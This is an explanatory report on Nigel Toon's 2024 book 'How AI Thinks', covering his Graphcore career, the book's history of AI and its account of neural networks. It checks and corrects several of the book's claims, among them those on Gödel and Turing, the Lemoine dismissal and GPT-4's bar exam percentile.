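# Nigel Toon's "How AI Thinks" (2024): how the book explains artificial intelligence

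## Nigel Toon, the book and its purpose

*How AI Thinks* (2024), by Nigel Toon, introduces artificial intelligence (AI) to general readers. Toon is an engineer and a co-founder of Graphcore, a company in Bristol, England, that designs computer chips for AI. The book describes how AI developed, compares it with human intelligence, and discusses its possible benefits and risks. Toon wrote it for anyone curious about AI, and especially for people who are afraid of it. He attributes their fear to not understanding how AI works.

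### An engineer and chip executive

Toon came to computing through hardware. His father, an electronics engineer who had worked on early computers in the 1950s, brought home part of an old one when Toon was about eight and showed him how its buttons had been used to program the machine. As a teenager, Toon soldered together his own computer from a kit. He then made his career in semiconductors, the silicon chips that computers run on. Creative Destruction Lab's *Nigel Toon*, a profile from a programme for start-ups, lists thirteen years at the chip maker Altera, where he built up the European business. He then co-founded Icera, which made modem chips for 3G phones and was bought by Nvidia in 2011 for $435 million. He went on to run two more chip companies, Picochip and XMOS. Graphcore spent two years inside XMOS before becoming a separate company in 2016.

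Toon (2026), in *Graphcore Co-Founder and Executive Chair, Nigel Toon, steps down*, dates the idea for Graphcore to a pub lunch in Bath in January 2012 with Simon Knowles, the other founder. The two spent the next couple of years travelling to meet AI researchers, many of whom became early investors. Research papers were just starting to feature large neural networks, programs that mostly multiply and add long lists of numbers, and Toon and Knowles designed a processor for that arithmetic. It had more than 1,200 cores, small processors that share one chip and work at the same time, with special circuits for multiplying whole blocks of numbers. They put as much memory as would fit on the chip itself, because fetching numbers from elsewhere takes time and energy. The first version, the Colossus MK1, was named after the electronic computer at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking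 centre. Microsoft became its first buyer in 2018.

Graphcore did much less well as a business. Investors valued it at $2.8 billion in 2020, but in 2022 it lost $205 million before tax on sales of $2.7 million, according to Morningstar's *Bristol-based AI chipmaker Graphcore bought by SoftBank*. In July 2024 the Japanese investment group SoftBank bought the company, a deal that Toon (2024), in *Graphcore joins SoftBank Group to build next generation of AI compute*, called "a great outcome for our company". The companies did not disclose the price. SiliconANGLE (2024) cited a Bloomberg figure of around $600 million, and sources in Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024) put it below the nearly $700 million that investors had invested. Toon blamed a lack of scale, as Graphcore had 500 people and its competitors had tens of thousands doing the same work.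 Former employees told Sifted that Graphcore had made poor commercial and technical decisions.

Toon stayed on after the sale, first as chief executive and later as executive chair, and left on 31 July 2026. He has since moved into investment, founding BlankPage Capital with Ekaterina Almasque (Sifted, 2025). The fund backs young semiconductor and AI companies. He has also sat on the board of UK Research and Innovation, the public body that funds much of Britain's research.

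Designing chips for neural networks requires knowing what those networks compute, down to the single multiplication, and Toon can explain the hardware from experience, which few popular writers on AI can do. He also names the researchers he has talked to: Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks; Demis Hassabis of DeepMind; Andrew Ng; and Jürgen Schmidhuber. But his expertise is in processors, and other people developed the learning methods that run on them. He was also selling AI hardware while he wrote, which gave him a commercial reason to want the public not to fear AI. He is open about his business in the introduction, though readers may still want to know that the praise at the front of the book comes from an engineer at Microsoft, Graphcore's first customer. None of this makes his account of how a machine learns less likely to be right,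 but there is more reason to doubt the passages on risk and control, where his argument supports his commercial interest.

### Editions and structure

Torva, an imprint of Transworld within Penguin Random House, published the book in Britain on 8 February 2024. The hardback had 320 pages and cost £22, according to Clarke's *Graphcore’s CEO Nigel Toon authors AI book, goes on the road*. The promotional tour Clarke lists included one trade show, Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, and several book and arts festivals in places like Guernsey, Felixstowe and Buxton, so Toon evidently meant what he said about general readers. The e-book and an audiobook narrated by Joe Jameson came out on the same day as the hardback, and the paperback followed on 6 February 2025 (LoveReading, 2025). A Romanian translation by Iulian Comănescu, *Cum gândește inteligența artificială* (2026), keeps the order of the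 parts and chapters.

The subtitle refers to how people built AI, how it can help them and how they can control it. The book is Toon's first, according to the Australian bookseller Abbey's.

Toon wrote the book during 2022 and 2023, partly on trains and planes. The first chapter opens with ChatGPT, the chatbot released in November 2022. The most advanced system in that chapter is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so the book's remarks on what AI can and cannot yet do describe AI as it was about three years ago.

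The book has an introduction, nineteen chapters in three parts, and a glossary. Part 1, which runs to nearly ninety pages, is about how AI became possible. It starts with AI that people already use, in cars that read speed-limit signs and banks that query an odd card payment, and then goes back to the early computers. Three chapters on the technology take up fifty of its pages, an unsurprising emphasis given that Toon is a chip designer. He says this background will also help readers see why AI will not run out of control.

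Part 2 is the shortest, at sixty pages, and Toon first takes up the question in the title there. He compares AI with the intelligence of humans and other living things, arguing that context turns data into information, from which knowledge and then intelligence grow. He also asks whether a machine could ever be conscious, and whether an AI could keep reprogramming itself until it far surpassed people, a supposed event called the singularity. Part 3 is a hundred pages long and covers practical matters. It describes what AI can do in fields such as healthcare, the harm it may do through bias, loss of privacy, smart weapons and economic upheaval, and the controls Toon thinks it needs.

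The publisher's free online sample of the book includes the table of contents, the introduction, chapter 1 and the start of chapter 2, up to page 23. This report draws directly on that sample. For the later chapters, it relies on reviews, interviews and other published text, each cited where it is used.

### Why Toon wrote it

Toon says that people keep asking him about AI, among them doctors, lawyers, civil servants, a British prime minister and members of the royal family. Many tell him that they don't understand it and that it scares them. He thinks they are scared because they don't understand it, so he sets out to explain it. He considers textbooks unsuitable because they require more mathematics and computer science than most people know.

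Toon suggests that the fear of AI is "perhaps" rooted in unease about humanlike machines, similar to the "uncanny valley" described by the Japanese robotics professor Masahiro Mori. People warm to a robot or cartoon figure that looks a bit like a human, but find it creepy when the likeness gets too close. Toon says that at the first test screenings of the animated film *Shrek*, the heroine, Princess Fiona, looked so lifelike that children cried when she appeared. In his view, people who learned more about AI would see that, like any other machine, it is a tool that follows a method humans gave it, has limits and is under their control.

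It is a friendly way into the subject, but the example gives Toon's argument less support than it needs. Mori's valley concerns how a machine looks and moves, and a child who cries at Fiona has no view about what Fiona might do next. The fear that an AI system will make decisions nobody can check is different, and learning how the system works could ease that fear or make it worse. Toon acknowledges the risks and gives part of the book to them. Still, he tells readers in the introduction that AI "can be kept firmly under human control", so they get the conclusion before the explanation that is supposed to lead to it.

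As well as reassuring readers, the book appeals to their ambition. Toon ends the introduction by saying that people who take the time to understand how AI thinks "will end up inheriting the Earth", and the publisher's blurb, in Penguin's *How AI Thinks* (2024), describes them as "about to win big". After publication, Toon still seems to have seen AI as a tool for making people cleverer. Growth Talks advertises its podcast interview, *Nigel Toon on How AI Thinks* (2024), as covering his reasons for thinking that it may be a mistake to pursue artificial general intelligence, a machine as capable as a person in all areas.

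### Program, network, parameter, language model

Toon's explanations rely on a handful of technical terms. The oldest is the program, a list of instructions that a computer carries out one after another. When Toon first switched on the computer he had built as a teenager, for example, the keyboard did nothing and the screen stayed blank, because the machine had no instructions for either. He had to write a program that included every step needed to check the keyboard for a pressed key and put the matching character on the screen.

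Machine learning is a way to build a program without writing out every step. For example, nobody has managed to write good rules for telling from a photograph's pixels whether it shows a cat. With machine learning, people collect many photographs, label the ones with cats, and let the computer adjust a program until its answers fit the labels. Toon describes this as letting computers learn from information "rather than telling a computer what to do, step by step". He is right that people no longer write the rules for recognising a cat, but the description could mislead, because the computer still exactly follows the instructions people wrote for adjusting the program.

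In most current AI, the computer adjusts a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units, each of which combines numbers from the layer before. For example, a unit that receives the numbers 3 and 2 might multiply the 3 by a weight of 0.5 and the 2 by a weight of −1, then add the results, 1.5 and −2, to get −0.5. It then adds another number, the bias. If the bias is 1, the result is 0.5. Often, a final step leaves positive results unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In a network for photographs, the first layer takes in the brightness of each dot, and the last layer gives a score for each possible answer, such as "cat".

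The weights and biases are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They usually start out random, so the first answers are no better than guesses. For each labelled example, the computer measures the error in the answer, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have reduced it, and moves the parameter a little in that direction. After many rounds, the answers become good. Toon compares parameters to the connections between brain cells, although each parameter is only a stored number.

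A large language model is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. Given the start of a sentence, it produces a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might follow. The computer picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. ChatGPT works this way, after further training to answer questions and follow requests. In chapter 1, Toon prints ChatGPT's reply to a request for a press release on the discovery that the moon is made of cheese, with quotes from a cheese expert and from a mouse who is building a rocket. The reply reads like a real press release, even though the discovery is false. Toon warns that ChatGPT gets facts wrong, which can happen because a likely continuation of a text isn't always true.

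GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, has around 175 billion parameters by Toon's figure. To produce each word, the computer has to multiply nearly all of them by other numbers and add up the results. Graphcore designed its chip for this sort of work.

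## The book's history of AI, from early computers to ChatGPT

Toon opens the introduction with a line from Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work underlies computer science: "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience." The Romanian edition adds the date, 1947. Turing said it in a London lecture about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he had designed but nobody had yet built. It would keep its instructions in the same memory as the numbers they worked on, and Turing saw that such a machine could learn by altering its own instructions as it ran. In most machine learning today, the instructions stay fixed and only the parameters change, but the aim is the same.

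According to Toon, reaching that aim took clever methods, advanced semiconductor chips to do the computing, and the internet to make information easy to share. An introductory chapter from the technical publisher Manning similarly describes AI as dependent on data, computing power and algorithms together.

### The first learning machines and the name "AI"

Work on learning machines began before the field was called artificial intelligence. In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, described a simplified brain cell that adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Physics World's *Goats, sports cars and game shows* dates the pursuit of a learning machine to their model, although the model itself could not learn. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, which learned by adjusting the weights on its inputs whenever it gave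 a wrong answer.

In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and used a new phrase, "artificial intelligence", in the title of their proposal. (The Financial Times's review of Toon's book also dates the term to 1955.) The four men conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and hoped that ten researchers could make a significant advance in one summer. Their agenda included neural networks, but for much of the next half-century most AI researchers wrote rules by hand instead.

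### Gödel, Turing and the number of moves in chess

The chapter on the birth of AI also contains what looks like the worst error in the history, an account of the limits of computing in which very little is right. A Goodreads reviewer quoted page 38 in August 2025, where Toon says that an AI good enough to beat the best human players of chess or Go "can't deduce what moves are possible" and learns a winning strategy instead. Toon then says that Kurt Gödel explained this "mathematical complexity problem" in his incompleteness theorems. According to the same reviewer, Toon also credits Turing with showing that a machine can perform any operation, though some "might take an infeasibly long amount of time", and says that Gödel called this the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem.

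David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the decision problem in a 1928 logic textbook. They wanted a procedure that would take any formula of first-order logic, the logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", and determine in a finite number of steps whether it is true however its symbols are interpreted. For example, the procedure should accept "If everyone loves someone, then someone is loved" and reject "If everyone loves someone, then there is one person whom everyone loves".

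Gödel's 1931 paper dealt with another question, whether a fixed set of axioms and rules could settle every statement of arithmetic. He numbered every formula and proof, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers, and then built a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system". The sentence is false if the system proves it, and otherwise it is true but has no proof in the system. So any consistent system that covers enough arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine could check, leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor refute. (Gödel's own proof needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, which J. Barkley Rosser removed in 1936.) Gödel's second theorem states that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

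Turing answered Hilbert and Ackermann in 1936, a few months after the American logician Alonzo Church did so by another method. To define a procedure, Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules. One such machine can imitate any other whose table is on its tape, which is perhaps what Toon means by "any operation". But Turing's main result was that there are problems no such machine can solve.

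The usual modern version of the argument concerns whether a program will ever stop. Suppose somebody wrote a checker that answered this correctly for any program and any input. A second programmer could use it to build a contrary program. This program takes the text of a program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. It then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When the contrary program is given its own text, it runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so nobody can write one that is always right. Turing translated questions of this sort into formulas of logic. A procedure that decided every formula would also answer these questions, so no such procedure exists.

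*Gödel’s Legacy*, a forum post for lay readers, calls incompleteness and undecidability "two sides of the same coin", and a form of Gödel's theorem follows from Turing's. If a reliable system could prove or refute every statement that a given program stops, a computer could decide whether any program stops by searching through the system's proofs, which Turing showed is impossible.

A computer could in principle solve chess and Go, because the board is finite and the rules can keep games from going on forever. It could list every line of play and work backwards from the final positions to the best first move. Ordinary programs list the legal moves in a position almost instantly, but the number of positions further on is enormous. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Perfect play would therefore take extremely long to compute, though a faster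 computer would shorten the time.Speed and time can't solve an undecidable problem, because no single program gets every case right. A program may still get many cases right, such as recognising that a program that prints one word and quits will stop. Confusing the two kinds of problem matters in this book because it describes how faster chips made AI possible.

Gödel's theorem does appear in arguments about AI, for another reason. *Will AI Succeed?* discusses it under the question of whether mathematical thinking is computable, alongside an argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas. He argued in 1961 that people can see the truth of the sentence the system cannot prove, so their minds are not machines. Turing had in effect already replied in the same 1947 lecture that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". The theorems limit only machines that never make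 mistakes. Toon quotes Turing's line in the introduction, right after a story about a Meta chatbot that insulted Mark Zuckerberg, so it reads like a remark about chatbots.

### Programs and the women who wrote them

ENIAC, an American electronic computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 vacuum tubes. Its first programmers, six women, set it up for each new problem with cables and switches. From 1948, computers could hold their programs in memory, as Turing had wanted. Programmers could then store, copy and improve their work, and writing software became a trade of its own.

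Toon gives women a prominent place in this history. Flaherty's review for the electronics site eeNews Europe, *How AI Thinks brings AI to the people*, lists Ada Lovelace, Grace Hopper and Margaret Hamilton among the book's pioneers. In 1843, Lovelace published what TechTarget's *25 women pioneers who shaped AI's evolution* calls the world's first machine algorithm. It set out the steps for computing a sequence called the Bernoulli numbers on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer. According to Antikythera's *The Prehistory of Computation*, nobody built the machine in Babbage's lifetime. In the 1950s, Hopper developed early compilers, programs that turn instructions convenient for people into code a machine can run. Hamilton led the team that wrote the onboard flight software for the Apollo moon missions. When the lunar module's computer became overloaded minutes before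 the first landing, the software dropped less urgent jobs and kept the landing routines running.

One Goodreads reader of Toon liked this material but found it out of place in a book on AI. The criticism has some merit, because all three women worked on programs that people write step by step, an approach that machine learning departs from. Lovelace has the closest link to Toon's subject, because she wrote that the engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing named this "Lady Lovelace's objection" in 1950 and answered, in part, that a machine might learn.

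Toon also seems to argue, in some form, that the treatment of women changed the course of computing, judging by the title of Hunt's (2024) Evening Standard review, *A fascinating tale of how AI grew and the surprise role of misogyny*. The historian Mar Hicks, author of *Programmed Inequality*, makes the fullest British case for this view. As a guest on AIhub's *The Good Robot Podcast* (2023), Hicks argues that Britain lost its lead in computing by discarding its women technologists. Women did much of the operating and programming in the civil service until managers realised how much power computers would bring. The managers then tried to replace them with men, many of whom did not want the work or soon left it. The resulting shortage of programmers pushed the government towards a few big centralised machines just as the market was moving to smaller ones. If Hicks is right, Toon, as the founder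 of a British chip company, has good reason to include the treatment of women in his history.

### Smaller transistors

A transistor does a vacuum tube's switching job in a speck of silicon. Bailiwick Express' *AI is still just in the foothills* (2024) reported a talk at the Guernsey Literary Festival in which Toon said that semiconductors "made all this possible", as chips had gone from four transistors to 100 billion. The number has doubled between 34 and 35 times, or roughly once every 22 months since the first four-transistor chips of about 1960. Toon added that cars improving at this rate would now travel at 200 times the speed of light. A car that started at 60 miles an hour and became 25 billion times faster would exceed 2,000 times the speed of light, so he must have used some other measure.

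Dennard scaling explains why shrinking transistors improved chips for so long. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues showed that if engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in proportion, its power use falls in step with its area, so a chip can hold more transistors, and run them faster, without getting hotter. Wikipedia's *Moore's law* dates the end of this pattern to the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much without current leaking through transistors that were supposed to be off.

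After that, chip makers could no longer make a processor run faster each year, so they turned to many processors working side by side. In slides for a 2026 Stanford workshop, the computer architect Hennessy shows the performance of general-purpose processors flattening around 2012 and specialised chips taking over. Neural networks suit such chips well. Arena Magazine's *Teaching Sand to Think* credits the present boom to hardware with many small units working at once and memory close by, as on Graphcore's processor. Such hardware also uses a lot of electricity. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that power supply now matters more to AI than a chip's peak speed.

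The book discusses Moore's Law, the rule about how many components fit on a chip. In April 2025 a Goodreads reader complained that Toon uses it as an example of a well-defined problem, then immediately calls it a prediction and a challenge to the industry. Flaherty writes that Toon covers the lesser-known Dennard scaling "while dodging Moore's Law", but may only have meant that Toon makes little of it.

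The descriptions are compatible, although the reader sees a contradiction here. APNIC's *Chipping away at Moore's Law* (2023) recounts that Gordon Moore of the chip maker Fairchild observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for another decade. Moore later called this "a wild extrapolation", and in 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Companies then planned their products around it. Ben Lee, in Penn Engineering's *Is Moore's Law Really Dead?*, describes how the software industry came to rely on chips improving at a regular, exponential rate. When everyone relies on a prediction, it becomes a target for chip makers, and a target with a number and a date is a well-defined problem. If the reader describes the passage fairly, Toon's fault is that he skips this explanation.

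### Networks that learn to see

The present kind of AI can reasonably be dated to 2012. Marshwood Vale Magazine's *UpFront September 24* (2024), written after a conversation with Toon, mistakenly applies that date to AI in general, describing it as existing "in different guises since 2012", although the field got its name in 1955. In 2010 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li started the ImageNet contest, in which programs had to identify what was in photographs outside their training data. WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* recounts how two doctoral students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network called AlexNet in 2012. Their paper with Hinton reports that the right answer was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

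Of all the episodes, AlexNet best supports Toon's view of what caused AI. It was a convolutional network, which slides the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture and so can find an ear anywhere in it. Yann LeCun had used that design to read handwritten digits in 1989, but researchers had lacked the data and computing power to train a large one. Li's team had collected its photographs from the internet and paid people online to label them, and the students trained on 1.2 million of these for five or six days with two graphics cards. The cards were ordinary products made for video games, so the chip industry had helped start the AI boom largely by accident. Toon and Knowles, who had met for their pub lunch in January 2012, were early in thinking that AI needed its own chip.

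In 2016 AlphaGo, a system from the British company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. It analysed the board with convolutional networks, much as AlexNet analysed photographs, and used their output to choose which legal moves to explore. Toon told Marshwood Vale Magazine that an estimated 240 million people had watched. He said China and its neighbours were seeing the technology of the future while Britain argued about Brexit.

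### The transformer, ChatGPT and the claims in chapter 1

Language took longer, because the meaning of a word can depend on another word far away. Recurrent networks read a text one word at a time and kept a running summary. Early words faded from the summary, and each step had to wait for the one before, which left most of a parallel chip idle. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published the transformer, which weighs every word directly against the others. According to Manning's *Beyond recurrence*, this preserves relationships between distant words and allows parallel computation. Vaswani's team trained its best translation model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors, and other researchers could now build far bigger models and train them on much of the text on the public internet. OpenAI did so with GPT-3 in 2020 and reached the general public with ChatGPT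 in November 2022.

Toon says that ChatGPT was originally based on GPT-3, which is a simplification. OpenAI said at launch that it was based on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, a line of improved descendants of GPT-3 that had finished training in early 2022. The figure of 175 billion parameters is for GPT-3. OpenAI did not publish one for the model ChatGPT started with, or confirm the 1.7 trillion that Toon gives for GPT-4. He also calls ChatGPT the fastest-growing application ever, with over 100 million users in two months, but Meta's Threads broke that record in July 2023, while he was still writing.

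His account of Blake Lemoine is wrong in a way that matters more. Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed in June 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, and Toon says that he "went to the press after being dismissed". In fact Google had put Lemoine on paid leave when the Washington Post published his story on 11 June, and it dismissed him on 22 July, saying that he had broken its rules on protecting company information. Toon's order of events turns an employee who lost his job after speaking out into one who spoke out after losing it. (Toon adds that LaMDA now goes by the name of Bard. Google renamed Bard on 8 February 2024, the day the book came out.)

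The third claim is that GPT-4 scored 75 per cent on the Uniform Bar Examination, the test for new lawyers in much of the United States, and so reached the "top ninetieth percentile". The 75 per cent is a scaled score of 298 out of 400, not the share of questions answered correctly. The percentile came from OpenAI. Eric Martínez's *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) found that it seemed to be based on a February sitting, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July. Compared with July's candidates, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile. It was at about the 62nd among first-time candidates. Among those who passed, it was at about the 48th overall and only the 15th on the essays. Martínez posted a version of the paper online in May 2023, while Toon was still writing, so the book could have taken account of it. GPT-4's score was still above the pass mark in every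 state that uses the exam.

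## How the book explains machines that learn

Toon introduces learning with the example of a child learning to recognise cats. A picture on a phone is only a set of dots, which he calls data, and data means nothing without context. Telling a small child "This is a cat" supplies that context and turns the data into information. After seeing a few more cats, the child can generalise, which Toon calls building knowledge, and then shows intelligence by pointing out every cat in sight. He thinks that animals, plants and even single microbes gain intelligence in this way, and that AI methods now let computers do something similar. Macro Hive's *Nigel Toon on How AI Thinks and How We Can Control It* (2024), a podcast episode released a month after the book, also lists "data vs information" among its topics.

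The account fits a network trained on labelled photographs. The dots are the data, the labels are the context, the trained parameters hold the knowledge, and naming the cat in a new photograph shows the intelligence. But machines need far more examples than the cat story suggests. Toon says that a child who has met the family cat recognises any other almost instantly, even a cartoon one, while AlexNet's makers used roughly 1,200 labelled photographs for each of its thousand categories. Language models fit the account less well, because nobody has to label the text they first train on. The network predicts the next word, and the computer compares the prediction with the word that actually follows in the text.

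### Information with and without meaning

Toon gives a whole chapter to Claude Shannon, one of the four men behind the Dartmouth proposal. Shannon had defined information quite differently in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He measured it by how uncertain the receiver is before a message arrives:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible message, and Σ means adding the results for all the messages. A fair coin has two outcomes with a probability of ½ each. Since log₂ ½ is −1, each outcome contributes ½, and the toss gives 1 bit of information. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives only 0.47 bits, because the result is rarely a surprise. Shannon wanted to know how much a telegraph or telephone line had to carry, and for that purpose he ignored what the messages meant.

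The two ideas of information can lead to opposite results. A screen of random black and white dots takes one bit per dot to send, since no dot helps to predict the next. A picture of a cat takes fewer, because neighbouring dots tend to match. The random screen therefore holds more information in Shannon's sense and none in Toon's. The remark "This is a cat" gives 3 bits to someone who had thought the animal equally likely to be any of eight kinds, whether or not the remark is true.

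Both uses of the word are reasonable, but readers need to know which one is meant. Flaherty says the book covers the Shannon limit, the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry bits with almost no errors. Toon would know that limit well from Icera, whose modem chips had to get as close to it as they could, regardless of what the bits meant.

The Goodreads reviewer who objected to the passage on Moore's Law also says Toon's definitions of intelligence and information are circular. The reviewer, who describes the posted text as a chatbot's kinder version of the original, quotes none of the definitions. The book's introduction gives the charge some support. Toon says that knowledge comes from information, but information also depends on knowledge, because somebody has to know what a cat is before they can tell a child.

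I don't think this is fatal, since the knowledge belongs to the parent and the information goes to the child.

The parent learned from somebody too, and Toon can explain where the series starts, because he says that babies are born knowing how to feed and see, thanks to software that evolution has stored in their DNA. He also writes that people use their intelligence to build machines that capture knowledge, which makes people more intelligent. This is a feedback loop, like compound interest, and its logic is sound. The weakness is that the account relies mostly on the terms "context" and "generalise", which the introduction explains only through the cat example. Pointing at cats is a good test, though, and engineers test networks in much the same way, with photographs they kept out of the training.

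### Space Invaders and the car that can't learn

Toon contrasts learning with the computer he built as a teenager, which needed instructions for everything it did. A chip with a ready-made operating system cost extra, so he built a device that plugged into the chip's empty socket and used a borrowed computer to start his own. He then set out to write his own version of *Space Invaders*, the arcade game by the Japanese engineer Tomohiro Nishikado. A programmer can divide the game into subroutines, short pieces of code that each do one job. One might move the aliens sideways until they reach the edge of the screen, then drop them a row and reverse their direction. Another might check whether a shot has hit anything.

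The same game shows what learning is useful for. In 2013 DeepMind trained a network to play *Space Invaders* from the dots on the screen and the score, adjusting its parameters to favour moves that led to more points. By 2015 a later version was outscoring a professional games tester, though nobody had written it a rule for dodging. The game itself still ran step by step, as Toon's did. Its programmers knew the rules exactly, so there would have been little point in learning them from examples. Learning was more useful for playing the game, because good play is harder to write down as rules.

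Toon's best example of the limits of learning is his car. It sometimes reads a 30 mph sign as 80, and it once reported that parking was not possible in a space he then squeezed into. He says it has no way of learning from experience, so it gives the same message every time he parks there. Most AI products have this limit because the manufacturer trains the network and then fixes its parameters before customers use it. ChatGPT can refer to something a user typed ten minutes earlier because that text is still part of its input, but the conversation does not change the parameters. The car is a useful example because the introduction says that computers "are learning from information", which could easily lead readers to imagine a chatbot that learns as it talks.

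### Parameters and features

Toon's explanation of the network contains a confusing mistake. The Goodreads reviewer who criticised the passage on Gödel also quotes page 34, which says that the hidden layers, those between the first and the last, learn "a hierarchy of generalized features (called 'parameters')". Networks do learn such a hierarchy. In an image network, early layers tend to respond to edges, and later ones to ears or whole faces. But as the reviewer says, these features are not parameters. A reader who combined this definition with the figure on page 20 would wrongly conclude that GPT-3 had learned 175 billion features.

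A single unit is enough to show the difference. Suppose that it receives the brightness of two neighbouring dots, where 1 is white and 0 is black. Its weights are 0.8 and −0.4, and its bias is 0.1. If the left dot is white and the right one is grey, with a brightness of 0.5, the output is

0.8 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.7.

If the right dot is black instead, the output rises to 0.9. If the left dot is black and the right dot is white, the total is −0.3, which the final step replaces with zero. So the unit responds most strongly to light on the left and dark on the right, a very simple edge that is called its feature. The unit's parameters are the numbers 0.8, −0.4 and 0.1, which stay the same for every picture.

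Training changes the weights and the bias. Suppose the output for the white and grey dots should have been 1. A common measure of the error, called the loss, is ½(output − target)², which here is ½ × 0.3², or 0.045. To find how the loss depends on a weight, the computer multiplies the difference between output and target, −0.3, by the input the weight acts on. This gives −0.3 × 1 = −0.3 for the first weight and −0.3 × 0.5 = −0.15 for the second. The bias counts as a weight on an input that is always 1, so its result is also −0.3. A negative result means raising that weight or bias would reduce the loss.

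The computer then moves each parameter by its result multiplied by a small fraction, called the step size. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.83 and −0.385, and the bias becomes 0.13. The output for the same two dots is now 0.7675, and the loss has fallen to 0.027. After ten steps the output would be about 0.98. The unit still responds to the same sort of edge, but small changes like these, made over many different examples, determine which pattern it eventually responds to.

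A unit in the middle of a large network has no target of its own, so the computer starts from the error in the final answer and works backwards, a method called backpropagation. If a later unit multiplies the middle unit's output by 2, raising that output by 0.01 raises the later unit's total by 0.02. The computer multiplies such effects together, layer by layer, to find how each parameter influenced the final error.

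According to the same reviewer, page 35 describes a tennis player who improves by repeated practice. The reviewer considers this a good first analogy for backpropagation, but says Toon uses it to illustrate people's habit of inventing reasons for what they did, though the reviewer says it doesn't show this. A player who hits the ball too far and then swings more gently is correcting an error, but the analogy omits the calculation that determines which way to move each of billions of parameters. The reviewer also objects to page 36's example of inductive reasoning, choosing a flat to rent on incomplete information, and would call that probabilistic reasoning. This objection seems too strict, since induction often means drawing uncertain conclusions from limited evidence, although the cats would have made a clearer example.

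### Parameters and synapses

Toon says that GPT-3's 175 billion parameters "are equivalent to" synapses, the connections between brain cells. He puts GPT-4 at around 1.7 trillion parameters and the brain at about 100 trillion synapses. By his figures, the brain has about 570 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters, and about 59 times as many as GPT-4. The Goodreads reviewer reasonably asks why he wrote "equivalent" and not "analogous".

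Weights are often compared to synapses because both affect how strongly one unit or cell influences another. But a synapse is a living junction that usually works by releasing chemicals, and its strength varies with recent activity. A network layer can also have far fewer parameters than connections, and synapses correspond to the connections if they correspond to anything in the layer. AlexNet's first layer has about 35,000 parameters but over 100 million connections, because it reuses the parameters at 3,025 positions in the picture.

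The number of parameters is a poor guide to a model's ability, though the comparison also suggests that AI will catch up with the brain once it has enough of them. In March 2022, DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat the larger GPT-3 on a wide range of tests, largely because DeepMind had trained it on more than four times as much text.

Toon gives no reference for his figure of 1.7 trillion parameters for GPT-4, but it is close to unofficial estimates that circulated in mid-2023. OpenAI has not confirmed the figure. It left the model's size out of its March 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety.

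### The "stochastic parrot"

Toon thought ChatGPT came close to passing Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and was good on narrow technical subjects. But he compared it to an overconfident "stochastic parrot" that strings words together without any obvious understanding. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues coined the phrase in a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. "Stochastic" means involving chance.

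Shannon's 1948 paper contains a purer example of such a parrot. He picked a word in a book, opened the book at another page, read until he found the same word, and wrote down the word after it. He then repeated the process with that new word. The result begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". Each pair of neighbouring words is plausible, but the whole is nonsense because each choice depends on only one earlier word. A language model usually picks its next word partly by chance too, but it can base the probabilities on thousands of earlier words. Its training also uses Shannon's mathematics. If the model gives the right next word a probability of ¼, the loss is −log₂ ¼, or 2 bits, and training lowers the average loss.

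Toon says that language models do well on "rote learning tests" such as the bar exam but "still lack common sense". The remark about rote learning is now out of date. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions computer-checked results on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem connected with prime numbers. Models could not have learned those proofs by heart, because the proofs did not yet exist.

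The evidence on common sense is less clear-cut. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged only 85.8 per cent. Part of the drop is expected, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time will get four independent questions in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. The researchers also selected for weak spots, keeping a question only if one of five models had got it, or the question it was based on, wrong at least once. Only 16 of the questions are specifically about common sense and everyday physics.

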